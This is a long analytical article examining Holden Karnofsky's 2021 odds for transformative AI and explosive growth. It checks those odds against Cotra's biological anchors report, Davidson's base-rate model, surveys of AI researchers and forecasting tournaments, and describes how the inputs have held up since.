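# Holden Karnofsky's 2021 odds for transformative AI and explosive economic growth

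## What Karnofsky said and which odds he gave

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) in 2014. By 2021 the foundation had recommended more than $1 billion in grants, and Karnofsky had just become one of its two chief executives, in charge of the half that tries to improve the very long-run future. In *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on his blog Cold Takes that year, he argued that the 21st century could be the most important in human history, most likely because of artificial intelligence.

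On 19 August 2021 the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours released episode 109 of its podcast, Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* (2021). Wiblin, the host, had read a preview of the blog posts and discussed them with Karnofsky for over two hours. Karnofsky makes the same case in the podcast as in the blog, but he gives odds of transformative AI by particular years only in the blog. He also gives no percentage for explosive economic growth in the podcast.

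### The terms

In his post *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (10 August 2021), Karnofsky defines transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", and compares this change to the Industrial Revolution, the Agricultural Revolution and the emergence of humans. For a fuller definition, he refers readers to a 2020 report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who counts AI as transformative if it drives world economic growth to roughly 20–30% a year. Cotra's definition is easier to check, because growth statistics would show whether it had been met, while people could disagree about whether the world had become different enough to meet Karnofsky's.

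Karnofsky narrows the idea of transformative AI with a second term, PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA is AI, whether one system or a collection of systems, that can automate essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology. He prefers the term to "artificial general intelligence" because PASTA need not match people at everything else. His odds are for something "PASTA-like enough" to count as transformative.

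Explosive growth means that gross world product, the world economy's total annual output, grows by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. An economy growing at 2% a year takes 35 years to double, while one growing at 30% takes a little over two and a half. Karnofsky thought that PASTA might push growth to 100% a year or more, so he expected the technology and explosive growth to come close together. They are still separate events, and their probabilities can differ.

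### The argument in the episode

Karnofsky's case, as he summarizes it for 80,000 Hours, has three claims. The first is that a civilization could eventually spread across the galaxy, live on computers and stay stable for a very long time. Its inhabitants would be what he calls digital people, simulations of human beings accurate enough to do whatever the original would do. Software can be copied, run at different speeds and placed in any programmable environment. It can also run wherever there is metal and energy, so digital people would not need an Earth-like planet. Control over the environment could keep their society stable. For example, a ruler could program a settlement to reset itself every time he lost an election. Karnofsky finds this prospect as frightening as it is attractive. He admits that Open Philanthropy had not closely examined whether digital people are feasible, because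 its staff found the idea intuitive and had met little resistance to it.

Few people would worry about such a civilization if it were 100,000 years away, but the second claim is that it could come much sooner. Growth of 2% a year would not be fast enough for that. Karnofsky guesses on air that at this rate the economy would be about four times its present size by 2100, and Wiblin corrects him to seven. The actual factor is just under five by 2100, and it reaches seven only after a full century. Over thousands of years, however, the percentage growth rate has itself risen, a pattern economists call super-exponential growth. Karnofsky thinks minds that can be copied could bring that pattern back, because more minds have more ideas, the ideas yield more resources, and the resources support more minds. Progress that would otherwise take 100,000 years might then take ten years, or one.

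In support, Karnofsky argues that the present pace of growth cannot be normal. At 2% a year for another 8,200 years, output would grow by a factor of about 3 × 10⁷⁰, and every atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's. So growth must eventually slow, collapse or change character. This is good evidence that the last two centuries are unusual, but weak evidence about the next century, because a limit thousands of years away is compatible with decades of ordinary growth. Karnofsky himself says that the current rate is "not going anywhere that crazy this century".

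The argument therefore depends on the third claim, that AI could automate research within the century. Brains already do science, and they are small and made of cheap materials, so Karnofsky sees no reason why a machine could not do the same work. He expects developers to get there by trial and error, as they did with programs that play board games. He stresses that training the first automated scientist might cost $100 billion, which would strain a government's budget, but that running copies of it would cost far less, and the copies could work on making the next ones cheaper. He says that all the available methods of estimating when this will happen, though "so far from perfect", point to this century, and tend to point to well before its end.

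In 2021, Karnofsky thought AI probably could not yet do everything a person can do in one second, and he imagined it progressing gradually to tasks that take ten seconds and then a hundred. He also named findings that would change his mind: that honeybees easily do something the largest AI models cannot come close to doing, that computing would stop getting cheaper after another ten years, or that nobody could build a training environment for some human tasks. He took most seriously the objection that computing power may not be what limits AI, and that the field may need fundamentally different algorithms.

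### How likely, on the recording

Karnofsky attaches only one percentage to his thesis in the interview, when Wiblin asks for the best objections. He answers that other people could reasonably hold different probabilities, but he has trouble with very low ones, because their guesses would still leave "more than 10% or something" for this being a "super important century". This off-the-cuff figure is a minimum for other people's estimates. It covers the period to the end of the century, with no earlier date, and it refers to the century's importance, which requires more than the arrival of transformative AI.

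Karnofsky reports a growth projection by David Roodman, an economic modeler at Open Philanthropy. Roodman's curve through all of economic history "goes to infinity" before 2100. Karnofsky adds that the economy cannot literally do that, because it would run into some limit or bottleneck first. He says a return to accelerating growth is "not something I'm confident in".

### The dated odds

Karnofsky published his odds on 17 August, two days before the episode came out. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he puts the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He repeats these figures on 24 August in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), and again in *AI Timelines*, which closes the forecasting part of the series.

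Because Karnofsky's figures are cumulative, they also imply what odds he should give at later dates if transformative AI has not yet arrived. They put a 90% chance on its not arriving by 2036 and a 40% chance on its arriving between 2036 and 2060. If it has not arrived by 2036, the chance that it arrives by 2060 is therefore 40 divided by 90, or about 44%. By the same calculation, if it has not arrived by 2060, the chance that it arrives by 2100 is one in three.

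| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance if it has not come earlier | The same, as an average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2036 | 10% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 2036–2060 | 40% | 44% | 2.4% |
| 2060–2100 | 17% | 33% | 1.0% |
| After 2100, or never | 33% | | |

Since Karnofsky wrote "more than 10%", the 44% is an upper limit; had he meant 15% by 2036, it would be 41%. The yearly chance more than triples after 2036 and then falls by over half. This rise and fall fits his reasoning on the recording, where he says the probability becomes high once someone can afford to train a very large model and researchers have had a few decades to work out the missing software. If that point passes without transformative AI, the likelier explanation is that something other than computing power was missing, and the wait could be long. Growth in rich countries was stagnating in 2021, and Karnofsky writes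 that this made him especially skeptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier, which also helps explain his low figure for the first fifteen years.

In the same post, he sees at least a 50% chance that, if transformative AI comes this century, humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens too, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable galaxy-wide civilization lasting billions of years. Multiplying the two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century by the first 50% gives 33%, and multiplying by the second gives 17%. These figures roughly match the 15–30% chance he gives that this is the most important century "in one sense or another". The "more than 10%" from the interview corresponds to this range, not to the "more than 10%" for 2036.

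A reader could accept the first step and still doubt the others. An AI revolution on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, but several more upheavals of that size might come before the galaxy is settled, and any of them could be the decisive one instead.

Karnofsky gives no equivalent odds for explosive growth. He repeats Roodman's dates in his 17 August post to answer people who find rapid change too strange to believe, but says there that he does not offer them as his main forecast.

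### Where the odds came from

Karnofsky did not calculate the three figures with a formula. He calls them his overall conclusion from several pieces of research:

- Cotra's biological anchors report estimates the computation needed to train transformative AI by comparison with brains and evolution, and asks when someone could afford it.
- Joe Carlsmith's report, on which Cotra draws, estimates how much computation would match a human brain.
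- A 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task.
- Tom Davidson's report on semi-informative priors derives a probability only from how long and how hard people have tried to build such AI without success.
- A second report by Davidson asks whether economic theory and history allow for explosive growth by 2100.
- Roodman's report extends the long-run curve of gross world product into the future.
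- A review of past AI predictions asks whether earlier hype is a reason to discount new forecasts.

Karnofsky did not give these items equal weight. He calls biological anchors the forecasting method he finds most informative, and describes the survey as consistent with his odds but "potentially not very informative". He uses the last four items mainly to argue that the claim does not need extraordinary proof. His dates therefore depend heavily on one report written by a colleague.

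All of this research except the survey came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky helped to run, as he notes beside his table of results. Open Philanthropy was also one of the biggest funders of 80,000 Hours, which Wiblin discloses at the start of the episode. Karnofsky says the foundation was already making large decisions based on the hypothesis, supported only by informal conversations and shared documents, when it set up a team to write the reasoning down. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) remembers "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" as an early slogan for what the team was investigating.

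Karnofsky's foundation paid its own staff to examine its own bet, so it had an obvious reason to favor a supportive answer. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky responds that the reports were meant to give critics something precise enough to attack, and that he and his colleagues did what they could to find out if they were wrong. Outside specialists reviewed most of the reports, with machine-learning researchers reading Cotra's and economists reading Davidson's on growth, and some disagreed on significant points. Nobody outside had reviewed Roodman's report or the study of past predictions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a deliberate attempt to find flaws in his argument, concluded that his odds were reasonable given the forecasts in the reports. This suggests he did not misread his sources, but such a check would not detect an error in Cotra's estimates.

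### His statements since 2021

In March 2022 the economics blog Marginal Revolution published an email in which Karnofsky restated his position, *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). He wrote that every version of the biological anchors analysis puts transformative AI before 2100, and that surveys of experts and the forecasting site Metaculus agree. He saw almost no specific arguments for a date after 2100. The email is firmer in tone than the interview, where he had spent several minutes on how the projections might fail, but it contains no new years or percentages. It is also a little hard to reconcile with his own earlier odds, which left a one-in-three chance of no transformative AI by 2100.

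By August 2025, Karnofsky had since joined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a member of technical staff, according to Clearer Thinking's *The most important century* (2025). He was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company is to take as its models become more capable. His view of what people can usefully do has changed a great deal. In 2021 the best he could say for his favorite research on making AI safe was "that could help, I guess". In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he lists 39 projects that he wants people to take up. As of 2026, he does not appear to have published a revised set of dated odds. Any he gave now would come from an employee of a company with a large commercial stake in the answer.

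## Estimates from the computing power of the brain

Karnofsky relied most on the report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, replaces the question of when transformative AI will arrive with the more measurable question of what year a developer could afford the computation to train it. To train a model, developers show it a large number of examples and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, until it performs well. Bigger models and more examples both require more computation, which Cotra counts in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report, justifies the focus on computation by noting that researchers had proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades earlier, but the methods only became competitive once there was enough computing power to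 use them. Epoch AI is a group that studies trends in AI.

### How much computation training would take

Cotra begins with Carlsmith's work on the brain. A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires between once every ten seconds and twice a second. Her central estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumes a transformative model would need ten times as much computing power to run, because the AI designs of 2020 seemed somewhat less efficient than brains.

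Training a model takes far more computation than running it, and nobody knew how much more. Cotra therefore makes six estimates, which she calls anchors, each from a different comparison with biology. The lowest is based on the 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs in its first billion seconds, from birth to about age 32. Cotra multiplies this by a thousand, mainly because machines need much more experience than children do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had already been trained on about as much text as a person could read in a hundred lifetimes.

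The highest anchor is the total computation performed by nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra supposes that our average ancestor since the first neurons was about as clever as a nematode worm, at 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Between these extremes are three anchors for a neural network of roughly the brain's size. For these, Cotra uses a formula:

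training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the model uses per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process what a person processes in one second. H is the horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. N is the number of horizons in training. It grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters, which she puts at about 3 × 10¹⁴.

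The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to write grammatical English gets useful feedback after almost every word, while one learning to plan a long project might wait months for it. Her medium range of horizons runs from about 17 minutes to 12 days, with its middle near nine hours (3 × 10⁴ seconds). At that midpoint, if F is 10¹⁶ and N is about 10¹⁴, training takes 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. With a horizon of a year, it takes about a thousand times more.

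The sixth anchor, the genome, uses a similar calculation with long horizons, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra then weights each anchor by how plausible she finds it:

| Anchor | Median training FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Time for better methods to halve the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years |
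| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years |
| More than any of these | | 10% | |

These weights are judgments, but Cotra has evidence for both ends of the range. At the low end, training AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore rules out anything lower and discounts figures up to 10²⁷, which removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises its median to the figure in the table.

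The high-end estimate, the evolution anchor, is based on how much computation evolution used. AlphaStar's training used less computation than evolution did in a single second, yet the system could do far more than the first jellyfish-like animals, so human engineers seem much more efficient than evolution. Cotra gives a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough for transformative AI. She treats the remaining 10% as no transformative AI this century.

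### When a developer could afford it

In Cotra's model, three trends make the required computation affordable. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending to double about every two years after that, until it approached 1% of the largest economy's output. Algorithmic progress would reduce the requirement at the rates in the table, but she capped the total reduction by 2100 at a hundredfold for the lowest anchors, a thousandfold for the medium horizon and a hundred-thousandfold for evolution.

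In a simplified version of Cotra's calculation for the medium horizon, she expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and, after six halvings of the price, about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ by 2040. She thought a developer might then spend $100 billion on the final training run, enough for 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Better methods would by then have reduced the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to 3 × 10³¹. The developer could still buy only about a twelfth of the computation it needed, but cheaper chips and bigger budgets would close the gap in the mid-2040s.

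Cotra's combined anchors gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Hadshar (2023), *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050. Karnofsky summarizes the result as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. His own odds are lower for 2100 and reach 50% slightly later. He says that he and Cotra both make their forecasts more conservative because the burden of proof is on anyone making such a claim, and that he does so more than she does.

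These are probabilities that a developer could afford the computation, which is different from building the AI. As Epoch AI notes, Cotra thought her model was too optimistic about early dates, because regulation or another obstacle could get in the way. She thought it was too pessimistic about late dates, because by then researchers would probably have found approaches that did not depend on scaling up 2020 methods.

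### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He compares it with a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power in 1988 and concluded that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can't infer how much AI needs from how much the brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He agrees that AI will require less hardware as knowledge grows, and that the rising supply of hardware will eventually be enough. But he thinks nobody can plot how fast the requirement falls, and that a careful estimate of the brain's computation doesn't help.

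Karnofsky published a reply that December. He accepted that the comparisons were loose but said they were mainly useful for setting bounds. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind search, so researchers with as much computation and better methods would probably not need more. If something other than computation then held AI back, developers would have strong incentives and several decades to deal with it. This argument is also his best answer to the objection he took most seriously on the podcast, that the field may need fundamentally different algorithms.

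The reply supports Karnofsky's odds for this century better than his odds for earlier dates. An upper bound of 10⁴¹ FLOP is a reason to expect transformative AI at some point if computing keeps getting cheaper, and Karnofsky says the evolution anchor alone implies about a 50% chance this century. But the bound is little help in estimating whether the date is 2035 or 2065. For that, Cotra needed the middle anchors, which depend on her judgments about horizons and training data. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, recalls changing the parameters in her spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and getting a median of around 2030.

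David Roodman, whose growth projection Karnofsky discusses on the podcast, reviewed the report in April 2020. His main criticism, in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, is of its "ecumenical" approach, which gives weight to several incompatible anchors. This may have mattered little in practice, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the estimates.

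Ted Sanders and a co-author give a much lower forecast in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), putting the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4%. They multiply the probabilities of ten conditions, including that researchers invent the algorithms (60%), the AI learns faster than people do (40%), running it costs less than $25 an hour (16%), and cheap, capable robots are available (60%). War, regulation, pandemics and economic depression must also not derail the work.

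Long chains like this tend to produce small numbers, since even ten conditions at 60% each multiply to 0.6%. The calculation works only if every condition is necessary and each probability is estimated as if the earlier conditions had been met, and it isn't obvious that either is true here. AI that could automate research might transform the world without cheap robots, or might help to design them. It might also help to make chips and lower its own running costs. But removing the condition on robots raises the result only to 0.7%. Also removing the condition on chip and power production, and raising the chance of cheap running costs to 50%, brings it to about 4.5%. To get close to Cotra's figures, a critic therefore has to dispute most of the chain. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* treats computation as the main driver of progress and reaches 47%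 for the same deadline, more than a hundred times the chain's original result.

### How the inputs have held up

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040, and gave a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Among other changes, Hadshar reports, she raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy in 2025 almost tenfold, because chips had improved, large companies paid less for them than she had assumed, and developers were using them more efficiently. Her new odds rise quickly until 2040 and slowly afterward. She told a reader who questioned this that spending on AI could not keep growing at its current pace past the 2040s or so, and that the chance of success in any one year would fall once that growth slowed. Karnofsky's odds also rise more slowly after 2060.

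Hadshar also replaced Cotra's figures for prices, spending and algorithmic progress with those of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, and kept the training requirements the same. The median moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow much more slowly. They thought the largest training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, but developers had passed that figure by 2023. However, they expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did.

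Her largest error was in forecasting algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drawing on John Crox's 2025 check of the figures, finds that her forecasts for spending and prices were fairly close. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they improved by about 200%. Together with more computation, this made AI training 10.7 times more effective each year instead of 3.6 times. With the corrected numbers, a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development, gives 2030 as the date for human-level AI.

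Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress toward transformative AI would be slower, because researchers could not work directly on such a broad goal. Alexander argues that she should have assumed faster progress instead, because matching AlexNet at image recognition was by then an easy problem with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced AI still had plenty of room to improve.

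The gap is larger still under a more recent estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, or more than 46,000-fold over six years. Cotra's halving times of 2 to 3.5 years would give a three- to eightfold gain over the same period, which is smaller by about four orders of magnitude, or two if the true rate is threefold a year. A 46,000-fold gain would also exceed the total improvement Cotra allowed by 2100 for every anchor except evolution.

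Faster algorithmic progress does not mean that all her requirements have been met. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* predicted that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Cotra's own 2020 inputs imply 4 × 10²⁶. If methods have improved sixfold a year since 2020, the table's requirements can be updated and compared with those two forecasts:

- The lifetime anchor now requires about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Developers passed this long ago, which counts strongly against it.
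- The short-horizon anchor requires about 2 × 10²⁶, which lies between the two forecasts.
- The medium-horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave the most weight, requires about 6 × 10²⁹, more than a thousand times either forecast.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, even the short-horizon requirement is still at least thirty times too high. Correcting this rate therefore makes an early date much more likely, but on Cotra's central assumption the computation is some years away.

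The corrected growth rates also partly support the critics' objection that computation might not be the main constraint. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the computation available for training grew 3.6-fold each year while methods became three times as efficient, so better methods mattered almost as much as more hardware. But the improvements in methods still came as fairly steady multiples of computing power, as Cotra expected, and Alexander sees no sign of the fundamentally new approach that Yudkowsky thought would make her calculation irrelevant.

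### How close AI is to automating research

Karnofsky's PASTA allows a more direct test than counting FLOP, by asking how much of a researcher's work AI can do. In 2020, Cotra already thought that networks trained with short horizons could do much of a research assistant's job, such as finding citations, summarizing papers and writing routine code. PASTA would also have to complete whole projects, which can take months.

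One measure of progress toward that is how long the tasks AI can finish would take a person. Using measurements by the research organization METR, Alexander wrote in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that AI could do most tasks that take people seconds, was moving through those that take hours and was about to reach those that take a full day. He also cites a guess by the AI Futures team's forecasters that AI would have to manage tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. By that guess, AI at the start of 2026 still had to manage tasks at least ten times as long. The comparison is rough because, as Alexander warns, METR's measurements do not translate perfectly into real work. He judged that AI's contribution to its own improvement had barely begun to have effects, so the fast progress until then had come mostly from human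 researchers and larger data centers.

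## Surveys, forecasters and base rates

Cotra's forecasts depend on assumptions about computation that few people can check. A simpler approach is to ask the people who build AI when they expect it to match humans, and Karnofsky considered one such survey alongside her report.

### What AI researchers expect

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. About a fifth of those contacted, 352 people, replied. Most estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061. Karnofsky reads the results as about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. His own odds are close to these, except that he gives a lower chance for 2036. He points out that machines able to outperform workers at every task would be at least as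 capable as PASTA, so the researchers should have expected PASTA somewhat sooner.

Grace instead asked a random minority of respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable. Their median answer was about 120 years away, or roughly 2136. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better than humans could also do every job, and the date for occupations should be close to the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to the time the economy would need to deploy AI, but Grace had told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. A likelier explanation is that people who have just thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon or truck driver, notice more obstacles than people who picture "every task" in the abstract. Karnofsky gives the later dates one sentence in a table. They deserved more,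 because his two-thirds chance by 2100 looks bold beside a median of 2136.

AI Impacts, the group through which Grace runs the survey, repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions. In 2022 the median for "every task" was 2060, hardly changed after six years of progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In the 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes, the median was 13 years earlier, at 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. The median for "every occupation" moved from 2164 to 2116, still 69 years after the median for "every task". AI Impacts' later analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends combining the two sets of answers and showing how widely individuals disagree.

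The 2023 survey reached about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 of them answered. Such a low response rate could distort the results, so the organizers kept the invitation vague, paid respondents and compared them with nonrespondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia answered less often and expected human-level machines earlier, so a fuller response would probably have made the forecasts slightly earlier.

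A bigger worry is whether AI researchers can forecast AI at all. Karnofsky saw signs that they were "not thinking too hard about the matter", and compared relying on them with asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. The 2024 edition of the survey supports his doubt. More than 1,000 researchers responded in December 2024, and their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

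### A forecast from failure alone

Tom Davidson's report on semi-informative priors sets aside everything people know about how AI works. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation when the field began in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort people were putting into AI and that nobody had yet succeeded. He treats each year, or each unit of research effort, as a trial that might have succeeded, and works out how likely later trials are to succeed, given the failures so far.

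The classic tool for this is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed in all of n trials, and nobody knew beforehand how likely it was to succeed, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial. With one trial a year since 1956, there had been 65 failures by 2021, so the chance of success in the following year was 1/67, or about 1.5%. The chance of success within the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). For the 15 years to 2036, that is 15/81, or about 19%.

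This is far above Davidson's own answer, because Laplace's rule starts from even odds of success in the first year, and nobody in 1956 had good reason to believe that. Davidson replaces the one-half with a much smaller number, based partly on how long mathematicians take to settle famous conjectures and how rarely a new technology transforms society. His central figure is 1/300. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 300), which gives only a 4% chance by 2036.

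Counting effort instead of years pushes the estimate back up. If research effort grows by 10% a year, for example, the 15 years to 2036 contain about three times as much of it as all the years before 2021. Davidson's central estimates combine several ways of counting:

| Method | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, one trial a year from 1956 | 19% | 37% | 54% |
| The same, with 1/300 for the first year | 4% | 10% | 18% |
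| Davidson's central estimate | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Davidson's range | 1–18% | 3–25% | 5–35% |
| Karnofsky's odds | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

Karnofsky describes Davidson's results as lower than his own odds "but not much lower". That is fair for 2036, but his odds for 2060 and 2100 are more than three times Davidson's. Davidson's method allows for the problem taking centuries or millennia, and treats that as more likely after every failure. It also excludes the evidence that moved Karnofsky most, such as Cotra's estimate of when the computation becomes affordable. To raise Davidson's 13% for 2060 to Karnofsky's 50%, that evidence has to be about seven times as likely if AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. To raise 20% to two-thirds for 2100, it has to be eight times as likely. A fairly good medical test provides evidence about that strong, so Karnofsky is right that he doesn't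 need extraordinary proof, but he does need fairly strong evidence.

The starting date matters less when trials are measured by effort instead of years. Dating work toward AI from the start of civilization, 10,000 years ago, gives a chance of only 0.15% by 2036 if each year counts as one trial. But most of the research and nearly all of the computation in those 10,000 years is recent, so the coming decades still account for a large share of the total effort.

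The method also takes no account of what AI has learned to do since 2021. With years as trials, five more failures lower the annual chance under Laplace's rule from 1/67 to 1/72, regardless of that progress. The method was a reasonable starting point in 2021, but as of late 2026 it leaves out most of the relevant evidence.

The Open Philanthropy review of past predictions found one main period of inflated hopes for human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect. A second boom in the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. People who remember earlier excitement about AI often propose a different base rate, that such forecasts have always been wrong, but Karnofsky concludes that there was no long series of failed predictions to hold against new ones. One failed period is still some reason for caution,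 but it is weak evidence against new forecasts.

### Objections about the burden of proof

In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* the philosopher William MacAskill argues that very few of a great many centuries can be the most influential, so the claim that ours is one of them needs unusually strong evidence. Karnofsky says his own main hesitation had been close to this argument. He calculates that there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all if humanity's future is about as long as its past, and tens of millions if civilization lasts for billions of years. In the second case, a century picked at random has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of being the most important.

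He replies that this century is not a random one, because humanity has billions of years ahead of it and people today live near the very beginning, when they are more likely to affect everything that follows. He thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that humanity will launch a stable galaxy-wide civilization within 10,000 years, or one in 1,000 per century. He acknowledges that his own 15–30% is more than a hundred times higher, and relies on the strangeness of recent economic growth and the youth of AI research to justify the difference.

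AI's short history closes much of that gap. Multiplying Davidson's 20% chance by 2100 by the two 50% steps from transformative AI to a lasting galaxy-wide civilization gives 5%, without considering what AI can do. But those two steps are Karnofsky's guesses, and MacAskill's argument applies most strongly to them. It barely affects the dates for transformative AI, which could arrive in a century that is not the most important one.

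Skeptics can also object that no established field of experts supports the forecast. Karnofsky agrees that none does, and he doubts that the subject even suits an academic discipline, because forecasting AI is more like predicting an election than studying political science. He imagines a critic telling him to come back when hundreds or thousands of specialists have examined each other's work and reached a consensus like that of climate scientists. He answers that there may be no time to wait, and compares the situation to the early signs of COVID-19. He also thinks that good rebuttals are more likely to appear once the claim is well known. Finally, he argues that someone who ignores every idea without a consensus behind it will never be early to an important problem. At GiveWell he had similarly concluded that some of the best charities might never have a randomized trial to support them.

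These answers are a good defense of acting on an uncertain hypothesis, but they don't make it more probable. Only the second answer could change the odds, because it could lead critics to look for flaws, and whether they found any would be evidence.

### What economists and forecasters expect of growth

Economists who study long-run growth thought explosive growth unlikely. In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Peter Christensen and colleagues (2018) asked specialists for percentile forecasts of average yearly growth in output per person up to 2100. No respondent's 90th percentile was above 6%, so each gave faster average growth at most a 10% chance.

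But average growth over most of a century can stay low even if growth explodes near the end. If output per person grew by 2% a year from 2010 to 2090 and by 30% a year after that, the average to 2100 would be 4.8%, still below 6%. If the explosion began in 2085, the average would just exceed 6%. The 6% limit is therefore evidence against lasting explosive growth that starts before about 2085, but little evidence against a later start.

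In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked more directly whether world output in any year before 2100 would exceed the previous record by more than 15%, half the threshold for explosive growth. The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other catastrophic risks. Over four months they made forecasts alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Because the answers to distant questions won't be known for decades, the organizers rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. That encourages careful thought but may make people less willing to give unusual views.

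The median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance of economic growth above 15% by 2100, and the median expert gave 19%, according to Hadshar in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. In a follow-up survey over the next few months, without rewards or teamwork, superforecasters gave 3%, experts as a whole 10% and the 23 AI specialists among them 5%. But the same experts gave a 16% chance by 2070, and the chance by 2100 cannot be lower than that. The AI specialists were even less consistent, giving 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. Answers this inconsistent are better evidence of a general attitude toward fast growth than of the probability respondents assign to it.

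The superforecasters' doubts were mostly about AI's effect on the economy. They gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, and they expected AI to be able to pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, among other feats, by 2060. Yet few of them thought growth would reach 15%. Karnofsky expected PASTA and explosive growth to come close together, but most of these forecasters thought very capable AI could arrive without explosive growth.

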